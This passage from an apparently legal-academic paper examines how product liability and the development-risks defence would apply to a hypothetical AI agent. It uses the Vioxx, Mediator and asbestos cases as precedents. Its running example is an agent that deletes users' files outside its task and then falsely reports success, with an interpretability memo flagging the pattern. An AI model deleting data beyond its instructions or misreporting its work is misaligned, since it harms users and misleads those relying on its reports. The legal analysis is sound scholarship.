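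Wagner advised the Bundestag to keep the defence, mainly because it hardly ever matters. Germany's Federal Court of Justice allows it for defects in design or instructions but not for manufacturing defects. Courts also judge defectiveness by the standards of the relevant date, so a safety technique invented later does not make the product defective in the first place. Wagner called the scope of the defence extremely narrow even in theory, and wrote that in 40 years of practice no manufacturer was known to have succeeded with it in Germany.

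This record should worry a developer that hopes to rely on the defence, but it does not rule out the defence for the agent that deleted files. The dangerous pattern is in every copy of the model, so it is a design defect. The record also contains little information about claims that never reached judgment. An injured person who expects to lose may settle for a small sum or not sue.

Germany already denies the defence to producers of authorised products that contain genetically modified organisms, if the defect stems from the genetic engineering. Wagner linked this stricter rule to the particular difficulty of foreseeing such risks. The risks of AI models are arguably also hard to foresee, but he saw no reason to extend the exception to other fields. Article 18 allows a member state to withdraw the defence only from specific categories of product, for reasons of public interest, and after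 notifying the Commission. Wagner thought it hard to justify singling out categories, and the German government did not propose to do so.

### How the user could obtain the memo

The user in variant A does not know that the memo exists. To get a disclosure order under Article 9, she has to sue and present facts and evidence that make her claim plausible. Her instructions to the agent, the agent's report and an account from the recovery firm would probably be enough. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, but only what is necessary and proportionate.

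National law determines how specific her request must be. She could ask for all pre-release tests concerning file deletion or false reports of success, without naming particular documents. A demand for all of the developer's safety research would probably fail, since the legislators wanted courts to prevent non-specific searches. She can also ask for documents that do not exist yet, because under recital 42 the developer may have to compile or classify evidence it already holds, for instance in a table of every red-team run in which the agent deleted something outside its task. The court can also order the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would help with interpretability data that are mostly long lists of numbers.

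The developer will probably call the memo a trade secret, but that does not exempt it from disclosure. The court must weigh the interests of both sides and of third parties, and can then limit who may read the document, restrict access to the hearing or release a redacted copy. Material covered by legal professional privilege is protected separately, so a developer may be tempted to conduct its safety reviews through its lawyers.

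Wagner considers the German protection for secrets inadequate and wants an *in camera* procedure, in which the judge and neutral experts see the confidential material but the claimant, and possibly her lawyers, do not. This might make courts more willing to order disclosure, but the user would depend on an expert to notice that an obscure pattern in the model's computations predicts file deletion.

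It is hard to tell how often anyone will use these rules. The German government estimated that they would cost companies about €26,000 a year. If that figure covers all companies in the country, the government expects very few large disclosures. A single request for a frontier AI developer's test records could cost more than that.

Article 9 applies only between the parties to the lawsuit. In variant B, the competitor holds the finding, so the user cannot use Article 9 to get it. The German bill gives her no right to documents held by third parties either. Wagner thought it would have been natural to include the product safety authorities, to which manufacturers must report problems, but he doubted that the Directive left Germany free to do so.

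### What a refusal to disclose proves

If the developer fails to comply with a disclosure order, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The court makes the same presumption if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. A missing log can count as a breach of a safety requirement where the law requires the product to keep one. Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

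Another presumption is meant for technically complicated cases. If the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link even after disclosure, she has to show only that the product was likely to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause. The legislators had AI in mind, and under recital 48 she does not need to explain how the system works to show that proof is too difficult. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

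None of the directive's presumptions concerns whether the defect could have been discovered with the scientific knowledge available. In the deleted-files case, the user has already proved the defect and the causal link, so a presumption of defect based on the developer's refusal to disclose evidence would not help her. A developer with a damaging memo might prefer to withhold it, accept that the court will presume a defect, and then argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

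A developer that pleads the scientific-knowledge defence while withholding its own research would probably fail, because it has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, and a judge is unlikely to believe its account of the limits of science without that research. But that result depends on how the judge weighs the evidence and on any further sanctions, which the Directive leaves to national law. The legislators could easily have barred a defendant from pleading the defence after refusing disclosure, but they did not.

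### What a disclosed memo proves

Suppose the developer complies and hands over the memo in 2028. The memo is dated November 2026 and describes the pattern and the behaviour that follows it. This is strong evidence of what the people who wrote it knew two months before the agent went on sale.

The court order that unsealed the developer's memo in 2028 does not change the fact that university researchers had no access to it in November 2026. If "accessible" means accessible to outside scientists, the memo was inaccessible at the relevant date, even if it clearly proves what the developer knew.

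Even after the memo is disclosed, the user can win only if the court accepts that the memo was accessible to the company that wrote it, or infers from it that published methods were enough to find the pattern. The description of how the team ran the test may be the part of the memo that best supports that inference.

Disclosure during the first trial can help later victims. If the agent deletes another customer's files in 2029, the developer may be held responsible for anything about the pattern that became public during that trial. Member states must publish their appeal courts' final judgments under the Directive, so a judgment that describes the pattern would make it accessible to every scientist. If the court orders confidentiality and leaves the technical details out of its judgment, the finding may stay inaccessible.

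### Variants A, B and C under the new Directive

In all three variants, the developer must prove the defence and cannot rely on its ignorance of published research. No court has yet decided how the defence applies to a company whose private knowledge is ahead of published science.

In variant A, the court can order the developer to disclose the memo and treat it as evidence of how discoverable the pattern was. Whether the memo itself belongs to the state of scientific knowledge is arguable. The better view is that it does and that the defence fails, because accessible knowledge is best read as a minimum. The developer's contrary argument is stronger than under the 1985 text, since it can now quote legislators who expressly set actual knowledge aside. But the developer also has worse facts to explain, because it could have sent out an update from January until June and had known since November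 what the update needed to prevent.

In variant B, the competitor's finding was inaccessible to the developer at launch, as it would have been under the 1985 text. Though untested, this point is about as settled as it can be. But the defence no longer depends only on the state of knowledge at launch. If the competitor published in April, the developer has to answer for the finding in June. Even without publication, the developer's monitoring logs may have recorded a series of deleted folders by then. A court that treats a company's own files as part of the state of knowledge would include those logs, and would ask whether anyone examining them could have recognised the defect. If the logs contained no sign of it and published methods could not have revealed the pattern, the developer should succeed.

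In variant C, nobody had found the pattern, so there is no memo for the user to request under Article 9. She could obtain records showing that the interpretability method existed and that the developer did not run it. Article 9 probably does not allow a court to order a new experiment, since recital 42 refers only to evidence that is already available. National rules on court experts may allow one.

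The unused method raises the same question as it did under the 1985 text. If the method was public, the developer's failure to use it is no excuse, and this is as settled as anything about the defence. If it was private, the answer is arguable and should follow variant A. Recital 52's exclusion of actual knowledge helps the developer less here, because the user is relying on what the developer could have found out, not on what it knew.

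The developer could still try to prove that the method would have missed the pattern, most convincingly by running the 2027 method on a stored copy of the 2027 model. Unlike a late disclosure order, a late experiment can bear directly on the legal test, because it shows what the method could find at the time. The experiment might reveal the pattern and so provide evidence against the developer, but declining to run it may well lead the judge to conclude that the developer has not proved its defence.

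## Drug makers that ran the decisive studies

The memo in variant A describes the dangerous pattern as though the team that found it were sure of it, but research results usually start out less certain. Someone sees an effect in a handful of tests, a colleague suggests a harmless explanation, and months pass before anyone repeats the work. If the agent does damage in the meantime, a court has to decide whether the early result was already part of the state of scientific knowledge.

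Courts have had to answer this question about medicines, because a drug's maker often runs most of the studies on it. In Australia, Merck successfully pleaded the development risks defence for its painkiller Vioxx, although one of its own trials had shown a large excess of heart attacks. In France, Servier failed with the same defence for Mediator, a diabetes drug. France took its rules from the 1985 Directive, and Australia's parliament adopted nearly the same wording in 1992.

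### What Merck's trials showed

Merck developed Vioxx in the 1990s to relieve arthritis pain without the stomach damage that older painkillers cause. Scientists soon suspected that it might make blood clots more likely. Blood vessels depend on a balance between thromboxane, which promotes clotting, and prostacyclin, which prevents it. Garret FitzGerald and his co-authors asked whether a drug like Vioxx might reduce prostacyclin while leaving thromboxane alone. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Merck Sharp & Dohme (Australia) Pty Ltd v Peterson* (2011), Merck's own scientific advisers thought that the data proved nothing, but that the company should actively pursue the hypothesis.

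In 1998, Merck began designing VIGOR, a large trial to compare the stomach complications of Vioxx with those of naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients on Vioxx took 50 mg a day, twice the recommended dose. The results came in March 2000. The Vioxx group had half as many serious stomach complications as the naproxen group, but five times as many heart attacks.

Merck thought that naproxen explained the difference. Naproxen makes blood platelets less sticky, much as aspirin does, so it might have protected the patients who took it. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether the ratio of five arose because Vioxx raised the risk or because naproxen lowered it. For Vioxx to be harmless, though, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of every five heart attacks. Even at a ratio of 1.72, the low end of the confidence interval, it would have had to prevent about two in five. But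 Merck could cite studies of patients with osteoarthritis and early Alzheimer's disease, in which serious clotting problems were no more common among those on Vioxx than among the others.

Merck gave the VIGOR results to the Australian regulator in April 2000, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published them in November. The article reported 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and four in the comparison group, but the full count for Vioxx was 20. The journal's editors disclosed the omission in an expression of concern in December 2005, after an internal Merck memo emerged in American litigation. The memo showed that at least two of the authors had known of the three missing cases more than four months before publication. The authors replied that these cases had occurred after a cut-off date fixed in advance. The signal was strong even without the three cases, but it looked somewhat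 weaker to the journal's readers than to Merck.

A second trial, APPROVe, settled the question by accident. Merck had started it in February 2000 to test Vioxx in people with a history of bowel growths, who could ethically be given a placebo for years. On 23 September 2004 Merck learned that the independent board monitoring the trial had found a significant excess of heart attacks and other clotting events. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide a week later.

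| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | about 8,000 | 2,586 |
| Compared with | naproxen | placebo |
| Heart attacks, Vioxx against comparison group | 20 against 4 | 21 against 9 |
| Ratio of risks (95% confidence interval) | 5.00 (1.72 to 14.29) | 2.53 (1.11 to 6.28) |
| When Merck learned the result | March 2000 | September 2004 |

### Why the defence succeeded for Vioxx

Graeme Peterson took Vioxx for back pain from May 2001 and had a heart attack in December 2003. He sued Merck and its Australian subsidiary for himself and other patients. In *Peterson v Merck Sharpe & Dohme (Aust) Pty Ltd* (2010), Justice Jessup of the Federal Court of Australia found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack and was defective, but he upheld the subsidiary's development risks defence.

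Jessup J distinguished a signal from a discovery. All the cardiologists who gave evidence agreed that VIGOR was a "worrisome and important signal", and he held that the subsidiary should have warned doctors by October 2000, a month before the journal article appeared. A company's duty to warn could therefore rest on a result that it had not yet published in a journal. But he thought that a defect was discoverable only once it could be "established at the scientific level", which did not happen until APPROVe. Until then, the claim that Vioxx caused heart attacks was a hypothesis with some evidence in its favour and a reasonable alternative.

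He added that Merck was at the forefront of research on its own molecule, so "Merck's own knowledge was the state of scientific knowledge". This is difficult to reconcile with the Australian government's explanatory memorandum, under which courts should consider the objective state of knowledge, not what the individual manufacturer knew. The statement is understandable, though, because Merck ran the two most important trials. If a court applied it to variant A, the memo would count against the developer.

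In Peterson's case the sentence helped the manufacturer, because Merck interpreted VIGOR to mean that Vioxx was probably harmless. As late as March 2004 one of its scientists, Dr Reicin, still considered this the best explanation of all the studies. Jessup J found that Merck had reached its view by reasoning and had not deliberately ignored the evidence. But if the leading company's knowledge is treated as the state of knowledge, its doubts also count, and it can keep the defence for as long as it is honestly unconvinced that its product is harmful.

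The case did not test whether an unpublished result counts as part of the state of scientific knowledge. VIGOR had been published before Peterson started taking Vioxx. The APPROVe data had been accumulating for years, but the trial was blinded, so the researchers could not see which patients were taking Vioxx, and Jessup J dated Merck's knowledge from the unblinding. Scientists blind trials to stop their expectations from influencing the results, whereas a developer that stores monitoring logs and never examines them has no comparable reason for not looking.

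Three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed with Jessup J about the defence. Peterson had argued that a defect is discovered once people know of a real and serious risk that it exists, even if the proof comes later. The judges replied that the state of knowledge included both VIGOR's results and the conclusions scientists could draw from them, and that those conclusions were uncertain. There were few heart attacks, so small changes had a large effect on the ratio, and the experts disagreed. In September 2004 FitzGerald himself had co-signed an article saying that some protection from naproxen, together with chance, could plausibly explain VIGOR's results.

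This reasoning has limited authority because Peterson's claim would have failed even without the defence. The appeal judges set aside his award of about A$330,000 because he had not proved that Vioxx caused his heart attack. He was a former smoker in his fifties with high blood pressure, and one cardiologist testified that a heart attack caused by Vioxx looks like any other. Mondaq's *Product Liability* (2012) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, apparently for the same reason. Merck had by then paid $4.85 billion to settle about 50,000 American lawsuits, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Merck Australia wins appeal in Vioxx lawsuit*, so few other courts had to decide what VIGOR proved.

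The reasoning also has weaknesses. Jessup J was not satisfied that naproxen's protective effect was large enough to explain the heart attacks in VIGOR, yet that explanation had kept the result from counting as knowledge. Tsui (2013) points out in *The State of the Art Defence* that the Australian judges did not refer to the European case law on the borrowed provision. Advocate General Tesauro had written that one researcher's isolated opinion was enough to defeat the defence. FitzGerald's hypothesis comes close to such an opinion, though he and his colleagues had raised a question about Vioxx and had not yet concluded that it was dangerous.

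### What counts as the defect

Jessup J saw another line of reasoning that led to the opposite result. He had found Vioxx defective partly because patients could expect its maker to warn doctors of the signal from VIGOR. If the defect was that a risky drug was sold without that warning, the state of knowledge in 2001 was plainly good enough to discover it, because writing the warning required only the signal.

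He rejected this argument. He wrote that the defect was something inherent in the composition of Vioxx, and that the defence could succeed even though enough was suspected to require a warning. The appeal judges agreed with his conclusion but described the defect differently, as an increased risk in some people combined with the absence of any "information, advice or warning" about it. That description makes it hard to see why the defence succeeded.

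An AI developer would face the same choice of definitions if it knew of a few runs in which its agent deleted the wrong files, but did not know why. It can argue that nobody had established the defect's existence if the defect is a flaw in the model, but not if the defect is selling an agent with access to people's files without mentioning those runs, because it already knew everything it needed to identify that defect.

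### Mediator and the documented suspicion

Servier sold Mediator in France from 1976 until 2009, officially as a drug for diabetics, but doctors widely prescribed it to suppress appetite. It damaged heart valves and could cause pulmonary arterial hypertension, which is dangerously high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. About five million people took it, and court-appointed experts estimated that it might eventually cause between 1,520 and 2,100 deaths.

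The French courts relied heavily on what scientists knew about other drugs. The body converts benfluorex, the active ingredient of Mediator, into norfenfluramine. It makes the same substance from the fenfluramines, a family of appetite suppressants. Researchers had linked the fenfluramines to pulmonary hypertension by 1995 and to valve disease by 1997.

France's highest civil court ruled against Servier for the first time on 20 September 2017, in the case of a woman who had taken Mediator between 2006 and 2009. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mediator, la Cour de cassation valide définitivement la responsabilité civile de Servier* quotes the central passages. The judges held that, given the state of scientific knowledge in those years, nobody could have been unaware of the two risks, so Servier could not rely on the defence. They added that suspicion alone, if seriously documented, obliged the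 company to inform patients and doctors. The leaflet in the box had mentioned neither risk. The woman received €7,650.

Two months later, in a case about a man treated from 2003 to 2009, the Cour de cassation considered a fuller version of Servier's argument. The company contended that only knowledge about benfluorex itself should count, and that far less norfenfluramine circulated in the blood of Mediator patients, 5% against 30% for fenfluramine. Servier considered the first case of valve disease, which doctors had reported in 1999, doubtful, and it acknowledged only two confirmed cases by 2008. An Italian report in 1999 had concluded that the available data did not show whether benfluorex was toxic to the heart.

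Merck had won in Australia with arguments much like these, but the French judges rejected them. They held that Mediator's similarity to drugs that experts had judged dangerous by 1997 should have led Servier to investigate the risk, and at the very least to inform doctors and patients. By 2003, international studies had also pointed to Mediator's possible role in valve disease, and the drug had been withdrawn in Switzerland (1998) and Spain (2003). The judges concluded that the state of knowledge had made it possible to detect the defect when Servier marketed the batches the man took.

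So Servier had to combine facts about several drugs and suspect its own. Tsui describes a 2002 judgment in which the Tokyo District Court took a similar approach to a supplier of infected snapper. The supplier had read the relevant literature, which mentioned infected fish in its own prefecture, and the court held that it could have made the connection.

### What the criminal courts found

The published evidence was enough for the civil judges to refuse the defence without deciding whether Servier had hidden anything. The criminal courts did examine the company's conduct, and in March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier companies and a former executive, Jean-Philippe Seta, of aggravated deception and of causing deaths and injuries through negligence. On appeal, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2023) upheld these convictions. It also convicted the six companies before it of fraud against health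 insurers and found that they had fraudulently obtained the drug's authorisation and its renewals. It fined them €9.2 million in total and ordered them to pay the insurers more than €415 million. Seta received a four-year sentence, with three years suspended.

The appeal court found that Servier knowingly concealed Mediator's appetite-suppressing effect from the drug's launch until its sale ended. It found that those responsible for marketing the drug also hid the similarities between its metabolism and that of the fenfluramines from doctors and patients. According to the court, Servier should have informed the authorities, doctors and patients of the risk of pulmonary hypertension from 1995, and of the risk of valve disease from 1997 at the latest.

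Servier therefore mainly hid the link between its drug and a danger that other scientists had already described. A doctor who had read about the fenfluramines in 1997, but did not know that the body turns Mediator into the same substance, had no particular reason to examine a Mediator patient's heart. Similarly, academics may publish a paper showing that AI models trained in a certain way become deceptive, but only the developer knows that it trained its model that way.

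The administrative courts, which decided whether the French State had also been at fault, set a later date from which it could be blamed. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mediator, le Conseil d'État exonère partiellement l'État de sa responsabilité*, the State's highest administrative court accepted that the health authorities had no information before mid-1999 about harmful effects connected with benfluorex. By the criminal court's dates, Servier should have raised the alarm two to four years before the regulator could be blamed for doing nothing. The dates are not strictly comparable, because the courts applied different rules to different defendants, but they fit the obvious explanation that the company understood its own molecule better than the regulator did.

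### When an early result becomes knowledge

The two outcomes differed partly because of the evidence. The warning from VIGOR had a credible alternative explanation, whereas by 2003 Servier faced several kinds of evidence from several countries. But the legal standards also differed. Servier would have had a decent argument for at least some of the years in which it lost if the French judges had required the danger of benfluorex to be scientifically established. Merck's subsidiary would have lost the defence from March 2000 if the Australian judges had required only a seriously documented suspicion.

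There is a good argument for the Australian standard. Large companies produce many worrying results, and most do not turn out to indicate a defect. In almost any drug trial, for example, some side effect will appear more often in one group than in the other. If each such result counted as knowledge of a defect, companies that studied their products thoroughly would lose the defence more often than those that did not, which would give them a reason to investigate less.

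However, the word "enable" in the defence favours a lower threshold. A clue can enable a discovery long before anyone makes it, and the word would be redundant if only established defects counted. Jessup J's standard also gives too much control to a defendant that runs the research, since it can decide whether and when anyone does the study that would establish the defect.

A preliminary result should probably count as part of the state of scientific knowledge when it gives competent researchers a specific reason to suspect the defect and they have a practicable way to check. A vague worry would not be enough, nor would a precise suspicion that nobody could test before the harm occurred. The European and English judges left open whether the result must also be accessible to outsiders.

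On this standard, Merck's subsidiary might still have kept its defence. VIGOR gave a specific reason for suspicion, but checking it took a long time. Jessup J accepted that it would have been unethical to give people with painful arthritis a placebo for a long period, and APPROVe, which avoided this problem, took more than four years. A judge could reasonably have found that no study begun in March 2000 would have produced an answer by May 2001, when Peterson started taking the drug. The outcome would be less clear for December 2003. Servier would have lost, because it had a specific reason for suspicion in 1997 and six years to investigate before the man in the November 2017 case took his first tablet.

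### An interpretability result that nobody has repeated

Suppose the memo in variant A is based on 46 test runs. In six of them, the agent deleted files outside its task and then reported success. The internal pattern appeared in five of those six runs and in two of the other 40. The team recorded this in November 2026, and nobody repeated the tests before the agent went on sale in January.

The match could be luck if the team searched many patterns. A single pattern that appears at random in seven of the 46 runs will appear in at least five of the six bad runs only about once in 11,000 times. But interpretability researchers often search a large number of internal patterns for one that fits. If this team had searched 100,000 patterns, each appearing in seven runs, it should expect about nine to fit this well by luck. The pattern might also have a harmless explanation, as Merck thought the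 VIGOR result did. For example, it might appear whenever the agent handles a long list of files, and the bad runs might have involved longer lists.

Under the approach of the Federal Court of Australia, the developer could therefore argue that it had a signal but had not established a defect. Under the French approach, the outcome would depend largely on what else was known. If academics had already published evidence that similar models deleted files and lied about it, their work would serve the same role as the research on the fenfluramines, and the memo would turn a general concern into a documented suspicion about this agent. Without such work, seven instances of an unexplained pattern might not be enough.

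If the test is whether there was a specific suspicion and a practicable check, the developer's position is worse than Merck's. The developer can test the one pattern named in the memo by running the agent on several hundred new tasks, with file lists of varying length, and seeing whether the pattern still precedes the bad behaviour. Because the pattern is fixed in advance, the problem of the 100,000 candidates no longer arises. The work might take days, rather than the years it can take for patients to fall ill. The developer had about two months before release, and under the 2024 Directive it probably had until the user lost her files in June 2027.

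The developer could reply that the methods are immature. In an earlier Australian case about contaminated oysters, which Tsui also discusses, the defence succeeded partly because the available virus test was new, few laboratories could run it, and it often missed the virus. That argument would help a developer whose method had found nothing, but it is less useful to one whose method had found something, unless the developer can show that the method also raises many false alarms.

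The six bad runs are a bigger problem for the developer than the pattern. Nobody could tell whether Vioxx had caused a particular heart attack, since people also have heart attacks without taking it, so the Australian judges needed large trials and argued about ratios. By contrast, a log of the agent's commands records which files it deleted and what it told the user afterwards. Even one such run shows that the agent can do this, whatever is happening inside the model. The developer can still dispute how often it would happen in ordinary use, and whether the testers had set an unrealistic task. But the fact that its interpretability team had not yet explained the behaviour is hardly grounds for claiming that the behaviour was undiscoverable.

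If the developer had repeated the tests and found that the pattern predicted nothing, the memo would be much weaker evidence. The state of knowledge would include that result, and the developer could fairly rely on the Australian judges' point that results count together with the conclusions they support, but it would still have to explain the six deletions.

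## American asbestos law and the knowledge of an expert

Unlike Merck and Servier, which had studied their drugs, the companies that sold asbestos insulation to Clarence Borel's employers never tested its effects on the workers who installed it. When Borel fell ill and sued, the companies argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger in time. American judges responded by holding manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, a standard they developed for companies that knew too little. In California, how the standard applies to a company that knows more than other experts depends on how a court reads one sentence from 1991.

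### Borel and the duty to test

Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, lung scarring caused by asbestos dust, left him unable to work. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his colleagues believed it dissolved in the lungs. He died before the trial, and his widow took over the lawsuit. A jury found six manufacturers strictly liable for failing to warn him.

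The manufacturers appealed, arguing that the danger was not foreseeable until about 1968. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Texas law and upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). It treated each manufacturer as an expert that "at a minimum" had to keep up with scientific research and was presumed to know the results. Doctors had described asbestosis in 1924 and reported cases among American insulation workers by 1934. Even an expert witness for the manufacturers agreed that the disease was common knowledge in the 1930s.

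The judges put even more weight on a duty to test. A manufacturer must do research in proportion to the danger of its product, and it cannot rely on others to warn of that danger. None of the six manufacturers had ever studied how its insulation affected the people who worked with it, or checked whether their exposure exceeded the limits that industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947.

Two surveys suggest what such research could have found. In 1945 a team examined insulation workers in naval shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. In 1965 Irving Selikoff and his colleagues published a survey of insulation workers in the New York area. Almost half had signs of asbestosis, as did more than 90% of those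 with over forty years in the trade. The manufacturers could presumably have done a similar survey much earlier, since it mainly required chest X-rays and access to older workers. They were in much the same position as the developer in variant C, which did not use a method it had that would have revealed the pattern.

### What the companies kept to themselves

The judges in *Borel* relied on published research. Letters that emerged in later lawsuits showed that some asbestos companies had tried to keep research from being published. In 1935 the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, whether the magazine could print something about asbestosis, a subject it had avoided at the industry's request. Simpson consulted Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, and told him that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better off the companies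 would be. Brown agreed that they should keep publicity to a minimum.

The following year, a group of asbestos companies began paying for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. Under the terms Brown set out, the results belonged to the companies, which would decide whether and how to publish them. In 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, reported that eight of eleven mice that had inhaled long asbestos fibres had developed lung tumours. He did not consider this conclusive, because the mice might have been unusually prone to tumours, and he wanted to repeat the experiment with better controls. He died in 1946 before doing so. The sponsors then had the references to tumours removed from the report, and a journal published it without them in 1951.

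Gardner's result in eight mice gave competent researchers a specific reason to suspect that asbestos causes cancer in people, and an obvious next experiment, although it was not proof. It was therefore more than a vague worry under the threshold suggested for the drug cases. Other doctors had published case reports of lung cancer in people with asbestosis since the mid-1930s, and Gardner's result would have given them a reason to take those cases more seriously. If a court judges such companies only by published science, they benefit from ignorance that they helped to create.

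### Beshada and the price of not looking

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court made a related argument about research that companies had never paid for. Workers and their survivors had brought six lawsuits over asbestos exposure going back to the 1930s. The manufacturers replied that until the 1960s American doctors had thought asbestos dangerous only in textile mills, where the dust was much thicker. They called this a "state-of-the-art" defence, meaning that scientists could not have discovered the danger when the companies sold the insulation. The court assumed for the purposes of its ruling that this was true, but still struck out the defence.

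The judges wrote that the state of the art, meaning the level of scientific knowledge, "is partly determined by how much industry invests in safety research". They thought the manufacturers had wrongly treated it as beyond their control. If manufacturers had to pay for dangers they had failed to discover, they would have a reason to look harder. The judges also thought it would be unfair to excuse a company because its own earlier neglect had left the danger unknown.

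A court could try to address this neglect directly by asking what scientists would have known if the industry had spent a proper amount on research. The judges doubted that any jury could answer that question. Experts in the history of technology would have to guess at the results of experiments that nobody did. The same problem would arise with AI. An expert might have to guess what interpretability researchers would have found by January 2027 if a developer had doubled its safety budget in 2024.

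The judges also wanted a product's price to include the cost of the injuries it causes, even unforeseen ones, because they thought it better to spread that cost among producers and buyers than to leave it with the victims. They quoted the law professor Page Keeton, who had asked why a company should be liable for a danger that only a genius could discover but not for an equally serious one that nobody could discover.

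The *Beshada* rule covered both dangers that more research would have revealed and dangers that no affordable research could have revealed. The incentive argument is persuasive for the first kind but does little to justify liability for the second, because extra spending would not have helped the company avoid those dangers.

### The retreat in Feldman

Critics objected to the rule at once. The law professor John Wade asked how an insurer could calculate a premium for a hazard that nobody knew about, and whether anyone would sell such insurance. Two years after *Beshada*, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court cited Wade and five other critical articles, including "Requiring Omniscience". The court wrote that it would not agree with *Beshada* if that decision made the limits of knowledge irrelevant in every warning case. It added that a warning that a product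 may have an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". The court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances but did not overrule it, and was still summarising the decision in a 2020 opinion.

The judges in *Feldman* made the expert standard more demanding. They expected a manufacturer to seek out reliable information that it could reasonably obtain, including complaints from doctors and consumers as well as scientific papers. They also required the defendant to prove that it could not have known of the danger, partly because the defendant "is the expert, often performing self-testing".

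Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, repeatedly gave her the antibiotic Declomycin between 1960, when she was a baby, and the end of 1963, and her teeth turned grey. Declomycin is a tetracycline, and articles linking tetracyclines to changes in teeth and bones had been appearing since 1956. Declomycin's maker, Lederle, told the jury that it had not known of the side effect, and the company's expert witness gave testimony that could be read to mean that nobody had established the link by 1962.

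But Lederle had written to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 16 November 1962 to propose a warning about tooth discolouration for all its tetracyclines. In 1963 the FDA replied that there was practically no clinical evidence to support such a warning for Declomycin. Years later a Lederle manager wrote to Feldman's father that the causal link had been "unquestionably demonstrated by our Company" by the time it wrote to the FDA. The judges held that Lederle had actually known of the danger by the end of 1962, yet it kept selling Declomycin without a warning until December 1963. They ordered a new trial.

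*Feldman* is therefore a useful precedent for the user in variant A, because the judges relied on the company's own letters even though the regulator remained unconvinced. It is an imperfect precedent because much of the evidence about tetracyclines had already been published, whereas no outside scientist had described the pattern reported in the memo.

### Known or knowable in California

Carl Anderson, an electrician, said he had breathed asbestos dust at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard between 1941 and 1976. In his case, the California Supreme Court let manufacturers present evidence of what science could have revealed at the time. It held that a claimant who relies on a missing warning must show the risk was "known or knowable", judged by the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge" of the time.

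An AI developer could argue that this wording excludes its memo, because other scientists cannot recognise a finding they have never seen and one team's conclusion is not a prevailing view. "Generally recognized and prevailing" seems to require more agreement than Advocate General Tesauro did, since he thought that one dissenting researcher was enough to defeat the European defence. The judges in *Anderson* also described strict liability as covering dangers "known to the scientific community", words that the Supreme Court of California used to summarise the rule in *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), a prescription drug case.

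The user could reply that "known" and "knowable" are alternatives, and that the reference to scientific knowledge only explains how to decide what was knowable. If the defendant knew of the risk, a court has no need to ask whether science could have revealed it. Three other parts of the opinion support her:

- The judges repeatedly described the requirement as "knowledge, actual or constructive".
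- They adopted the rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, under which a seller must warn of a danger if it "has knowledge" of it or should have.
- They told juries to consider the information "scientifically available to the manufacturer", which would include the manufacturer's own research.

Justice Mosk, who disagreed with part of the decision, wanted an express rule that if Anderson could prove the manufacturers had actually known of the danger, evidence about the state of the art would be irrelevant and the trial judge could exclude it. He acknowledged that actual knowledge may often be difficult to prove, but thought it possible with "adequately probing discovery" (discovery is the American procedure for obtaining an opponent's documents). The majority neither adopted nor rejected Mosk's rule; the question they had agreed to answer was whether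 a manufacturer could offer evidence that a risk was unknowable.

The user's reading is better. The judges required knowledge because nobody can warn of an unknowable risk, but a developer that has described a risk in a memo can warn of it. On the developer's reading, it could defeat her strict liability claim by proving that nobody else knew of the risk, which would be a strange result for a rule meant to be stricter than negligence. But the phrase "known to the scientific community" gives the developer a serious argument, and a trial judge might accept it.

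A warning claim also requires less certainty than the Australian judges demanded in the Vioxx case. The judges in *Feldman* cited decisions in which drug makers had to warn of a risk before anyone had proved that the drug caused the harm. But the user would have to show that a warning would have made a difference, for example by leading her to back up her laptop first.

### Claims that do not depend on knowledge

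In California, a claimant can avoid much of this argument by alleging a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Concurring in *Anderson*, Justice Broussard wrote that a claimant who relies only on this test can win "without regard to whether the manufacturer knew or could have known" of the problem. He cited a case in which a woman who had suffered toxic shock syndrome from a tampon won on this basis. The majority did not decide the point. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited the test to cases in which users can judge a product's safety from everyday experience.

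The test suits the deleted-files case fairly well. Few users understand how a language model works, but anyone can say that an agent asked to remove duplicate photographs should leave the originals alone and report truthfully what it deleted. The developer might answer that ordinary people do not yet know what to expect of AI agents, but that argument would be more convincing if the agent had made a subtle mistake in a complicated task.

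If the judge finds the matter too technical for this test, the user can rely on a comparison of the design's risks and benefits. Once the user shows that the design caused her loss, the developer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Mosk quoted an appeal court's view that the law in effect then treats the manufacturer as if it had current scientific knowledge of the risk. The developer could still show that no safer design was feasible when it released the agent.

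### Negligence, fraud and punitive damages

If a California court excluded the memo from the strict liability warning claim, the user could still sue for negligence, because a jury in a negligence case can consider what the company actually knew. She would have to persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have acted on the memo, at least by testing further, even though the finding was based on few runs.

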